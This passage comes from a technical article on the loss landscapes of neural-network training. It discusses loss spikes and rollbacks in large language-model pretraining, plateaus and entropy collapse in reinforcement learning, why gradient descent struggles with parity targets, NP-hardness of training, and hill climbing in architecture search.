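| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The solutions at 84.8% and 56.0% are equally good by training loss, so neither is a bad local minimum in the usual sense. They differ in population loss, so a theorem that every local minimum of the training loss is global would not rule out the worse solution.

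Plain SGD ended up at a bad minimum because, starting from weights that had memorised the wrong labels, it could fit the correct ones by changing the weights by only about 20% of their final size. With the penalty, altered images and momentum all added, the weights moved about 12 times their final size and the effect of the bad start disappeared. The penalty and the altered images change the landscape, because they change what the network is scored on. Momentum changes only how the search moves, yet on its own it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

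## Language models: practical experience at the largest scale

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If training uses each text only once, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss also estimates the population loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero. Nobody knows its value, so a loss that has levelled off could be close to the minimum or well above it.

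### Loss spikes

The people who train these models mostly struggle with a different problem, sudden spikes in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, counts these spikes in the training of six models. A spike is defined as a loss that exceeds the recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. The team saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 250 steps. After a spike they usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, and if that didn't help, they rolled back to an earlier one and discarded the steps in between.

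| Parameters (billions) | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

Near step 199,555, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team restarted from step 199,500, the loss usually spiked again at almost the same place. They got past it by rolling back to step 196,000, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and one stretch took more than forty restarts and another rollback.

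The Chinese company DeepSeek had similar trouble with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rollbacks helped only temporarily. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The spikes coincided with extreme values inside those sub-networks, and the router seemed to make them worse. The engineers kept training stable by having the router use slightly older weights than the rest of the network and by capping some internal values at 10. They say they don't fully understand why this works.

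*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in an entire run, so frequent spikes are not inevitable. Spikes can also be harmless. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a biology model, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same validation loss. But the chemistry model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) did not recover from its jumps in loss. A much smaller step size prevented them but led to a higher final loss.

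Some failures come from the computer's arithmetic and would not occur on the exact loss landscape. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 200 to every score should not change them. But in the 16-bit format common in training, numbers between 128 and 256 have to be whole. If two scores are 1.3 and 1.7, adding 200 turns them into 201 and 202, so the difference grows from about 0.4 to 1 and the probabilities change.

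Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that the Adam optimiser lets the scores drift in this way. Some of their runs looked healthy for most of training and then got steadily worse without recovering. In a 28-million-parameter model, lower precision in the last layer made this failure happen earlier. Using 32-bit precision in that layer prevented it, as did training the layer using stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

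### Steps that are too long for the curvature

Other spikes may come from steps that exceed the limit given in the first section, 2 divided by the sharpness. For the loss 50x², whose sharpness is 100 everywhere, the limit is 0.02. With a step size of 0.019, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. With a step size of 0.021, the factor is −1.1 and each jump is 10% longer than the last. If x starts at 0.01, the loss then grows from 0.005 to about 69 in 50 steps.

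The growth never stops on this quadratic. The curvature of a network's loss varies with the weights, so overshooting can carry them somewhere flatter. The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has a sharpness of a² + b² along the curve of solutions ab = 1. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 4. Suppose it starts at a = 2.2 and b = 0.5, near a solution with a sharpness of about 5. The loss rises from 0.005 to 0.44 in seven steps, then drops below 0.001 by the twelfth, and descent settles at a solution with a sharpness of about 2.9. On a training curve, this would look like a spike followed by a full recovery.

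*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares a similar two-parameter example to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley, and lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives closer evidence from a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer had about 10 million parameters, and its loss spiked seven times. Each spike came after the curvature along the gradient, rescaled to allow for Adam's step sizes, had stayed above the limit for a while. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent slopes, so after a period of small slopes the average is small and the steps get longer.

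Gradient descent can also train for a long time right at the limit of stability. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there, which they called the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. The sharpness measured at the end of training therefore depends partly on the optimiser's step size.

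### A steep valley with a gently sloping floor

In 2024, Wen and colleagues proposed that the landscape of language-model training resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. A two-parameter version is the loss 50x² − 0.1y, where x runs across the valley and y increases downstream. Suppose the estimated slope across the valley contains noise with a standard deviation of 10, which keeps pushing the weights up the sides.

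Larger steps move the weights downstream faster but leave them higher above the floor. The table shows the average result of 10,000 steps that start on the floor at a loss of zero.

| Step size | Drop along the floor | Height above the floor | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.001 throughout | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 for the last 1,000 steps | 0.91 | 0.03 | −0.88 |

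DeepSeek's schedule resembles the last row, with the step size staying at its peak for most of training and then falling to a tenth of that peak. For five of the six K2-Horizon models, the team kept the step size constant to the end of pre-training and averaged the last few checkpoints instead. In the valley picture, averaging has much the same effect as lowering the step size, because the average of points on both sides of a valley lies near the floor.

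### How the geometry changes during pre-training

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the landscape directly, mainly in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. They tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues and plotted the loss along one random direction at successive points in training. Sharpness was very low before training, jumped after the first step, and then fell steeply. In smaller networks, by contrast, Cohen and colleagues had found that the landscape went from flat to sharp.

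This helps to explain warm-up, the practice of starting with tiny steps and gradually lengthening them. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then plateaued around the end of the warm-up, and larger steps gave higher spikes. The same happened with Muon, a different optimiser. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak step size over an eightfold range, but doubling the peak step size once more did not lengthen it further. For comparison, DeepSeek-V4's warm-up took 2,000 steps and that of the largest K2-Horizon model took 4,500.

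The link to the 2/sharpness rule is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, whereas the learning-rate limit for an optimiser like Adam depends on the rescaled curvature.

Later in training, the amount of noise matters more. The noise is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size (the amount of text in each step). Zhou and colleagues trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Small batches led to wide, shallow basins, while large batches led to narrower ones with lower loss. They then cut the noise by a factor of 16 in three ways: dividing the step size by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or changing each by a factor of four. The three loss curves were nearly identical.

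Their theory says that, at noise level τ, the probability of ending in a given basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

F = L + (τ/2) ln det H.

L is the loss at the bottom of the basin and H is the Hessian there. For example, if a narrow basin has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the narrow basin is more likely only when τ is below about 0.043.

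The formula assumes that training lasts long enough for the weights to move freely between basins, which high barriers would prevent. The measurements don't show that the weights move between basins at all, because weights descending towards the bottom of a single basin could produce the same loss curves.

### How much the final loss varies

Repeated training runs of small language models end at similar losses. The losses would vary widely if the landscape had many basins of very different depth and luck decided which one a run reached. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model across runs that differed in both initial weights and data order. A difference of 0.008 changes the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1%. For a 124-million-parameter model, the figures in *Effective Learning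 Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the losses of repeated runs differed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average over the course of training.

In *PolyPythias*, the largest experiment with repeated training runs, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five models, which ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training went very similarly in most of the 45 runs, with a few outliers. Developers of the largest models rarely train one several times to compare the results, so the evidence from repeated runs comes only from much smaller models.

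Two models with the same loss can still behave differently. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, although how well they predicted text was relatively stable. The average scores of three runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) were closer, at 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds grew apart early in training. The predictions slowly became more similar again later in training for larger models, but never did for the smallest.

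Developers also rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the loss of larger ones. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. Such a formula would be of little use if the final loss depended heavily on luck.

The K2-Horizon team tested a related prediction on four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, each trained on 22 trillion tokens. After they divided each model's loss by its own final value, the four curves were nearly identical. The division guarantees that the curves meet at the end, but their agreement earlier in training supports the idea that training follows a regular course across model sizes. The test doesn't measure how accurately anyone could have predicted the final losses.

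None of this evidence can show that training reaches the global minimum. The sum of many tilted double wells, from the section on random functions, also gives consistent final losses, although much better minima exist. Its average loss per variable is the same for a hundred variables as for a million, so small runs would predict the losses of large ones. Consistent results are evidence against a single chance event deciding whether a run ends in a good or bad basin, but the effects of thousands of small chance events can average out to the same total in every run.

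The constant E has the same limitation. It is the loss that the fitted formula approaches as parameters and data grow without limit, given the training method. If every run stopped 5% above the best loss its network could reach, the formula would fit just as well. Zhou and colleagues gave a small demonstration that a loss can level off too high. When progress slowed, they quadrupled the batch size, and the loss fell well below that of the unchanged runs.

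### What surrounds a trained model

As the section on image classifiers described, a straight line between two separately trained networks often crosses a barrier of high loss. When developers train copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, the barrier between the copies is often lower or absent. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained five specialists from the same checkpoint, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and then merged their weights into one model. The merging took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains, which suggests that the specialists had stayed within one broad region of low loss. The team then trained the merged model further to correct its remaining weaknesses.

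In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little Gaussian noise to every weight of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested the altered models on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles. The larger the model, the larger the share of random changes that improved its score. Most of the improved variants were better at one task and worse at others.

This finding is compatible with the original weights being a minimum of the pre-training loss. Suppose two tasks have losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². Their average has its minimum at x = 0, but any small move from there improves one task and harms the other. Wherever a task's loss has a nonzero slope, about half of all tiny random moves reduce that loss. The finding is interesting because moves large enough to change a model's answers can still help.

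Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50 variants and chose each answer by a vote among them. This often matched reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7%. Of that score, 12.3 points came from problems the model had previously got wrong, and 19.0 from problems it had answered correctly but in the wrong format. The method failed on networks without pre-training.

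Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from the landscape. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They made each variant by giving the same frozen model a fixed random bias toward some tokens. On 500 competition problems, selecting and voting among these variants raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes reached 74.7% with the same number of trials, and averaging the weights of the best perturbed models gave only 62.0%. Dufour and colleagues concluded that variety, selection and voting explain the gains, though useful structure around the weights may also exist.

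*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment that made 300 random changes to each of 18 models, then tested the 20 best variants of each on new GSM8K problems to see whether their improvement lasted. In 12 of the models, at least one variant still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected variants did.

### Getting stuck in reinforcement learning

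After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At this stage the height of the landscape is the average reward, so the search goes uphill, and getting stuck is a practical concern.

One cause of plateaus is sparse reward. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of the average reward is p(1 − p), which is about p when success is rare. Under gradient ascent, p then grows at a rate of about p², so getting off the plateau takes a time of about 1/p, where p is the starting value, as it does for the three-weight linear network. A model that starts with one success in a million attempts needs about a thousand times as long as one that starts with one in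 a thousand.

Changing how solutions are scored can remove the plateau. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes problems that the original model failed on every attempt. After training first gave partial credit and then rewarded only complete solutions, the model went abruptly from failing these problems to mastering them.

The other cause is loss of exploration, or entropy collapse, in which the model settles on a few ways of answering and stops trying others. For example, a model might usually use a strategy that works 30% of the time, and try one that works 90% of the time only once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 attempts then has less than a 10% chance of including the better strategy. The average reward still slopes towards that strategy, but most updates contain no information about it. The K2-Horizon team encountered entropy collapse when training their smallest model on mathematics,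 and responded by alternating between mathematics and programming.

### Does reinforcement learning find new abilities?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models were ahead by 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures would fit a drop from 20 problems solved to 19 out of 30, which could easily be chance.

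In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) checked how many such reversals are statistically sound. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because base models ran out of space more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, the reversal was real for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, but two models with 7 billion showed no statistically supported loss.

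Other experiments suggest that training can produce new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent scored higher with two attempts per task than its base model did with sixteen. However, sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a reversal, since some of those that Yang confirmed appeared only at about 200. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers improved on puzzles with five and six.

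Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that more reliable steps can add up to a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, the chain works about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the chain works about one time in eight, and the model can solve a problem that was practically unsolvable before without having learned any new step.

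In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and replaced its choice of token only where the trained model preferred a different one. These replacements changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution. But a method that made it more likely to produce its own most probable solutions gave no consistent gain on these problems, so the training had done more than strengthen existing tendencies.

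Yang's explanation of the genuine reversals comes closest to a bad local optimum. On average, training improved the model's chances on hard problems. But on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model's success rate fell to zero because it kept giving the same wrong answer. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. In a separate experiment, models trained with four versions of reinforcement learning fell behind their common base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Supervised training produced a model that stayed ahead of the same base throughout, so there are weights that solve more of the problems but that reinforcement learning had not found.

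## Parity and other targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently

A language model can lower its loss just by learning which words are common, so training can begin with that. For some other targets, partial knowledge does not lower the loss. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and its label is +1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the hidden positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 10110 has two ones there, so its label is +1. A learning algorithm receives labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new strings.

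There are 2^n possible subsets, and a guess that is almost right predicts the label no better than a coin toss. If a guess includes every hidden position except one, it gives the right label exactly when the missing bit is zero, which is true of half of all strings. More generally, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated.

### A slope that is almost the same for every target

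This makes the gradient nearly useless. If the target is h and the network's output is p, the loss ½E[(p − h)²] has the gradient

E[p∇p] − E[h∇p].

The term E[p∇p] doesn't depend on the target, so all the information about the hidden subset is in E[h∇p], the correlation between the target and the gradient of the output. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared correlations of any fixed function with all 2^n of them add up to at most that function's mean square. If the gradient of the output has a mean square of G², the square of E[h∇p], averaged over all the parities, is at most G²/2^n.

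In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved this bound for any architecture, with either squared loss or a common type of classification loss. For n = 30, there are about 1.07 billion candidates, and the informative part of the gradient is typically no larger than G/32,768. An estimate from B random examples has an error of about G/√B, so detecting this part takes around a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs. Each additional bit doubles the number.

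Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent any parity. The networks learned less as n grew, and by about n = 30 they did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. A similar bound holds when the inputs are smoothly distributed numbers instead of bits and the target applies a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of them.

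### What the impossibility proofs assume

With exact arithmetic, even a tiny signal could be enough to learn from, so a proof that gradient descent fails has to assume that gradients are computed with limited precision. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) sets such a limit for a broad class of algorithms that never see individual examples. Each algorithm receives only estimates, accurate to within a chosen tolerance, of the probability that a random labelled example has a property the algorithm specifies. Gradient descent on the full dataset fits this description because it uses only averages over examples, computed to limited accuracy.

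Kearns proved that no such algorithm can learn parities efficiently, meaning with a polynomial number of queries whose tolerances are not exponentially small. The true answer to any one query varies little from one parity to another, with a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2). Suppose every query gets the average answer over all parities. At a tolerance of 0.01, this answer is acceptable for all but at most 2,500 parities, whatever n is, so each query rules out at most 2,500 candidates. Narrowing them down to one therefore takes at least about 430,000 queries for n = 30 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for n = 100.

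The labels in Kearns's theorem have no noise, and only the answers to the queries are inexact. The corresponding result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite allows each gradient an arbitrary error much smaller than a computer's rounding error.

Stochastic gradient descent is harder to rule out because it uses small batches, which can reveal individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 bound doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity, since a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the hidden subset from gradients on single inputs. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues worked out when this is possible in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021). Suppose the computer rounds each entry of the gradient to a multiple of ρ. If a batch has fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples, stochastic gradient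 descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If it has many more than log(n)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. For ρ = 0.001 and n = 30, these limits are 125 examples and a few million. The imitation requires a specially designed network whose training steps carry out the other algorithm, so it isn't evidence that ordinary networks can do this.

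### Forty examples and some algebra

The difficulty of noiseless parity comes from the search method, because Gaussian elimination solves the same problem easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 with an even label then gives the equation s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each example gives one such equation, and Gaussian elimination solves them all together. For n = 30, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and the solution takes tens of thousands of single-bit operations.

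Elimination is unreliable when some labels are wrong, because it combines equations and spreads their errors. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Noisy parity may be hard for any algorithm, not just gradient descent. Kearns noted that nobody knew an efficient method for it, and Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, list several cryptographic schemes that depend on its being hard.

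### Tree tensor networks

None of these proofs describes how the failure appears in the loss landscape. Furman and colleagues found a family of models in which bad local minima, the obvious explanation, do not cause the failure.

A tree tensor network combines its inputs in small groups, then combines the results, and so on up to the root of a tree. Each connection carries a short vector. A node that receives the vectors u and v outputs a vector whose c-th entry is

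Σ W[a, b, c] u_a v_b,

where the sum runs over a and b, and training adjusts the numbers in the table W. The output is linear in u if v is fixed, and linear in v if u is fixed, but it isn't linear in both together. If every node has only one input, the tree becomes a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

The network computes parity if (1, 0) represents the bit 0, (0, 1) represents the bit 1, and W[a, b, c] is 1 when c is the parity of a and b, and 0 otherwise. Each node then outputs the parity of the bits below it. For 32 bits, this takes 31 nodes with 8 numbers each, or 248 parameters. Other tables compute AND or OR, so these networks can represent any logical formula that uses each input once. They can also represent every parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to them.

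Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is global and has zero loss. "Minimum-norm" means that no other parameter setting gives the same function with a smaller sum of squared parameters. In the two-weight model c = ab, a = b = 1 is minimum-norm, but a = 10, b = 0.1 isn't, because it gives the same function with a larger sum of squares. The theorem applies to the population loss with squared error, for every target the network can represent. The condition isn't very restrictive, because gradient descent with very small steps preserves it, and a penalty on large weights pushes training towards it.

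Without the condition, bad local minima exist, and Furman and colleagues constructed one. Even from that minimum, a path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising. Along this path, the loss stays constant up to a minimum-norm setting of the parameters for the same function, which may be far away, and then falls.

The proof also suggests why descent can be slow. At a minimum-norm critical point that isn't optimal, some connections use fewer independent directions than the target requires. If a single node starts to send a signal in an unused direction, the output doesn't change, because the next node doesn't respond to that direction. If all N nodes in the affected part of the tree change together by a small amount t, the output does change, but only in proportion to t^N. With the right signs, this change lowers the loss, so the point is not a local minimum. The three-weight saddle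 is a simple case with N = 3.

### The parity saddle

For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues studied the point where every number in every table is ½. There, the network gives "odd" and "even" a value of ½ each for every input. They describe this state as halfway learned because each connection uses one of its two directions, but its predictions are no better than chance.

At this point every node ignores its inputs. The loss can fall only if the output depends on every bit, so all n/2 nodes that read the bits must change. The root must change too, because otherwise it always gives the two answers equal values. A small move of length s can therefore lower the loss by at most a constant times s^(n/2+1). Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least n/2. They conjecture that the order is n − 2 and checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

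To see how this could affect training, suppose the loss along the descent path is exactly −s^(n/2+1) and descent starts at s = 0.1. The table shows the time needed to reach s = 1, measured as the number of steps times the step size.

| Bits | Loss along the way down | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −s³ | 3 |
| 8 | −s⁵ | 67 |
| 16 | −s⁹ | 160,000 |
| 32 | −s¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹² |

The loss falls at every step in all four cases, and there is no barrier to cross. With 32 bits and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent would still need about 40 trillion steps.

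The delay depends heavily on the starting point. From s = 0.5, the time for 32 bits is only about 130. Furman and colleagues proved that the saddle exists and is very flat, but they did not prove that training comes close to it or establish how long it would stay there. Noise in stochastic gradient descent could also shorten the wait, and they leave a rigorous analysis of that effect to future work.

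Kearns's theorem also concerns a different problem from the saddle. The theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle is for the parity of all n bits, which is a single known function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity fixed in advance isn't necessarily hard to learn, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. The saddle is therefore a plausible explanation for the hardness, but nobody has proved that it is the cause.

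Unlike these trees, ordinary networks can use the same input many times, and small ReLU networks do have bad local minima, as Safran and Shamir showed. Tensor networks whose connections form a ring can have them too. Furman and colleagues suggest adding a copying operation to the trees, which would bring them closer to networks whose units multiply two linear functions. It remains open whether flat saddles distinguish hard targets from easy ones in the networks people train. But the trees show that a target can be hard to learn even when the loss landscape has no bad local minima.

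### Learning in stages

The saddle is so flat because many parts of the network have to change at once before anything improves. A target that rewards smaller changes should be easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with sets of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The label for each set was the parity of the k slopes. Networks trained only on this label learned more slowly as k grew, and once k was large enough, they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line did much better in 2,500 steps. The extra labels gave the networks a separate, easier task to learn first, much as partial credit did in reinforcement learning.

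Parity also becomes easier when the hidden subset is small. With 30 bits and a subset of three, there are only 4,060 candidates, so the bound on the informative part of the gradient rises from G/32,768 to about G/64. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such sparse parities, with 10 to 30 bits and subsets of two to four. For every combination of settings they tried with their main architectures, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. With k hidden positions among n bits, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries.

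In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests that the network was not searching at random, since a random search is more likely to end on its first try than on any later one. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even with different data, so the delay depended mainly on those weights.

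Their explanation is that training makes progress that the loss doesn't show. At the start, the gradient for weights attached to the hidden bits differs slightly from the gradient for the others. Each step amplifies this difference a little, but the predictions barely improve until the weights on the hidden bits stand out. For a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions together, Barak and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps spends almost all of its time before convergence with an error of at least 49%. A training curve can therefore stay flat for a long time while the network makes steady progress. The flat stretch also depends on the architecture. In wide networks with polynomial activation functions, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

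### Training in the worst case

Parity is hard for gradient descent even though another algorithm solves it easily. Other hardness results apply to every possible training algorithm. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights brings the training error on a given data set to a given value or lower. This holds even if each data point has only two coordinates and the required error is zero.

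The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dataset. Four ReLU units can form a long ridge across the plane, with a height that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. Froese and Hertrich placed data points so that each ridge could run in only a few directions, and the choice of direction stands for a choice in the puzzle. A network can fit all the points exactly if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Since any constant multiple of zero is still zero, getting within any constant factor of the lowest error is also NP-hard.

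An efficient training method that always found the best weights would therefore prove that P = NP. If P ≠ NP, gradient descent must get trapped or take too long on some datasets. These datasets may be very unlike real data, since the proof uses ones built to encode puzzles. The result also requires fewer hidden units than data points, since a wider network can fit any dataset that has no contradictory labels.

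These NP-hardness results still stand, because P versus NP is open. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's October 2026 solutions to 372 open problems brought it closer to being settled.

Some more precise lower bounds have lost their support because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis later that month with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it.

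One affected result is in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021). It used the hypothesis to show that fitting a single ReLU unit to n points with d coordinates takes about n^d time, up to a constant factor in the exponent, making brute force essentially optimal. Froese and Hertrich extended this bound to four units and zero error. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) assumed a stronger form of the hypothesis for some of its running-time bounds, but its proof that fitting a single unit is NP-hard doesn't depend on it.

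The bounds could still be true. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, and that the new algorithm gives no improvement for many other NP problems. The algorithm has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proven bound is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

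The proof of Kearns's theorem works by counting the parities consistent with the answers an algorithm has received, so the theorem holds however much computation the algorithm does between queries. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or even on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

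## Searching over architectures, training settings and programs

Gradient descent fails to learn parity, but Gaussian elimination solves it almost at once. Sometimes a better result comes from changing the method rather than the weights. People who build AI systems do this whenever they add a layer, try a larger training step or rewrite some code. The possible designs also form a landscape, but it usually has no slope to follow, because no network lies between one with three layers and one with four. Evaluating a single design can also take a whole training run.

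### Small changes to an architecture

Hill climbing is the simplest search method that doesn't use slopes. It tries every design that differs from the current one in a single respect, moves to the best of them, and stops when none is better than the current one. White, Nolen and Savani (2020) tested it in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, using benchmarks that list the results of networks other researchers had already trained.

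In one of these, NASBench-201, a design is a small circuit with six connections, each performing one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs with 24 neighbours each. The benchmark contains three training runs of every design on CIFAR-10. White and colleagues started a search from every design, using the average error of the three runs, the error of one run picked at random, or random numbers in place of the errors.

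| Height of the landscape | Local minima | Starts that reached the global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

If designs' scores were random, each design would have a 1 in 25 chance of beating all 24 of its neighbours, so we would expect about 625 local minima. The averaged landscape has about a thirtieth as many, so a design's quality must predict its neighbours' quality well.

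Many of the 55 minima in the second row come from noise. A lucky training run can make a mediocre design look better than the designs around it, and the search stops there. Averaging three runs removed more than half of these minima, and averaging more runs might remove others. When White and colleagues reduced the noise in two larger benchmarks, hill climbing with restarts beat several more elaborate methods. One of these benchmarks covers about 10¹⁸ designs, far too many to train, so a statistical model predicts each design's error. The predicted landscape may well be smoother than the real one.

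These spaces are also very narrow. Every design in them is an image classifier made of small building blocks, using operations that people chose in advance. No sequence of moves within these spaces leads to a language model. The results therefore concern designs close to ones that people already knew worked.

### Training settings and the edge of divergence

Training settings, or hyperparameters, include the step size and the batch size. In 2022, Pushak and Hoos tested whether each of a varied set of hyperparameter landscapes had a single valley, and found the landscapes highly structured. In most of them, only a few settings interacted strongly. Tuning each setting once, one after another, gave results competitive with many leading automatic methods. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) makes a similar claim about the region around the best settings.

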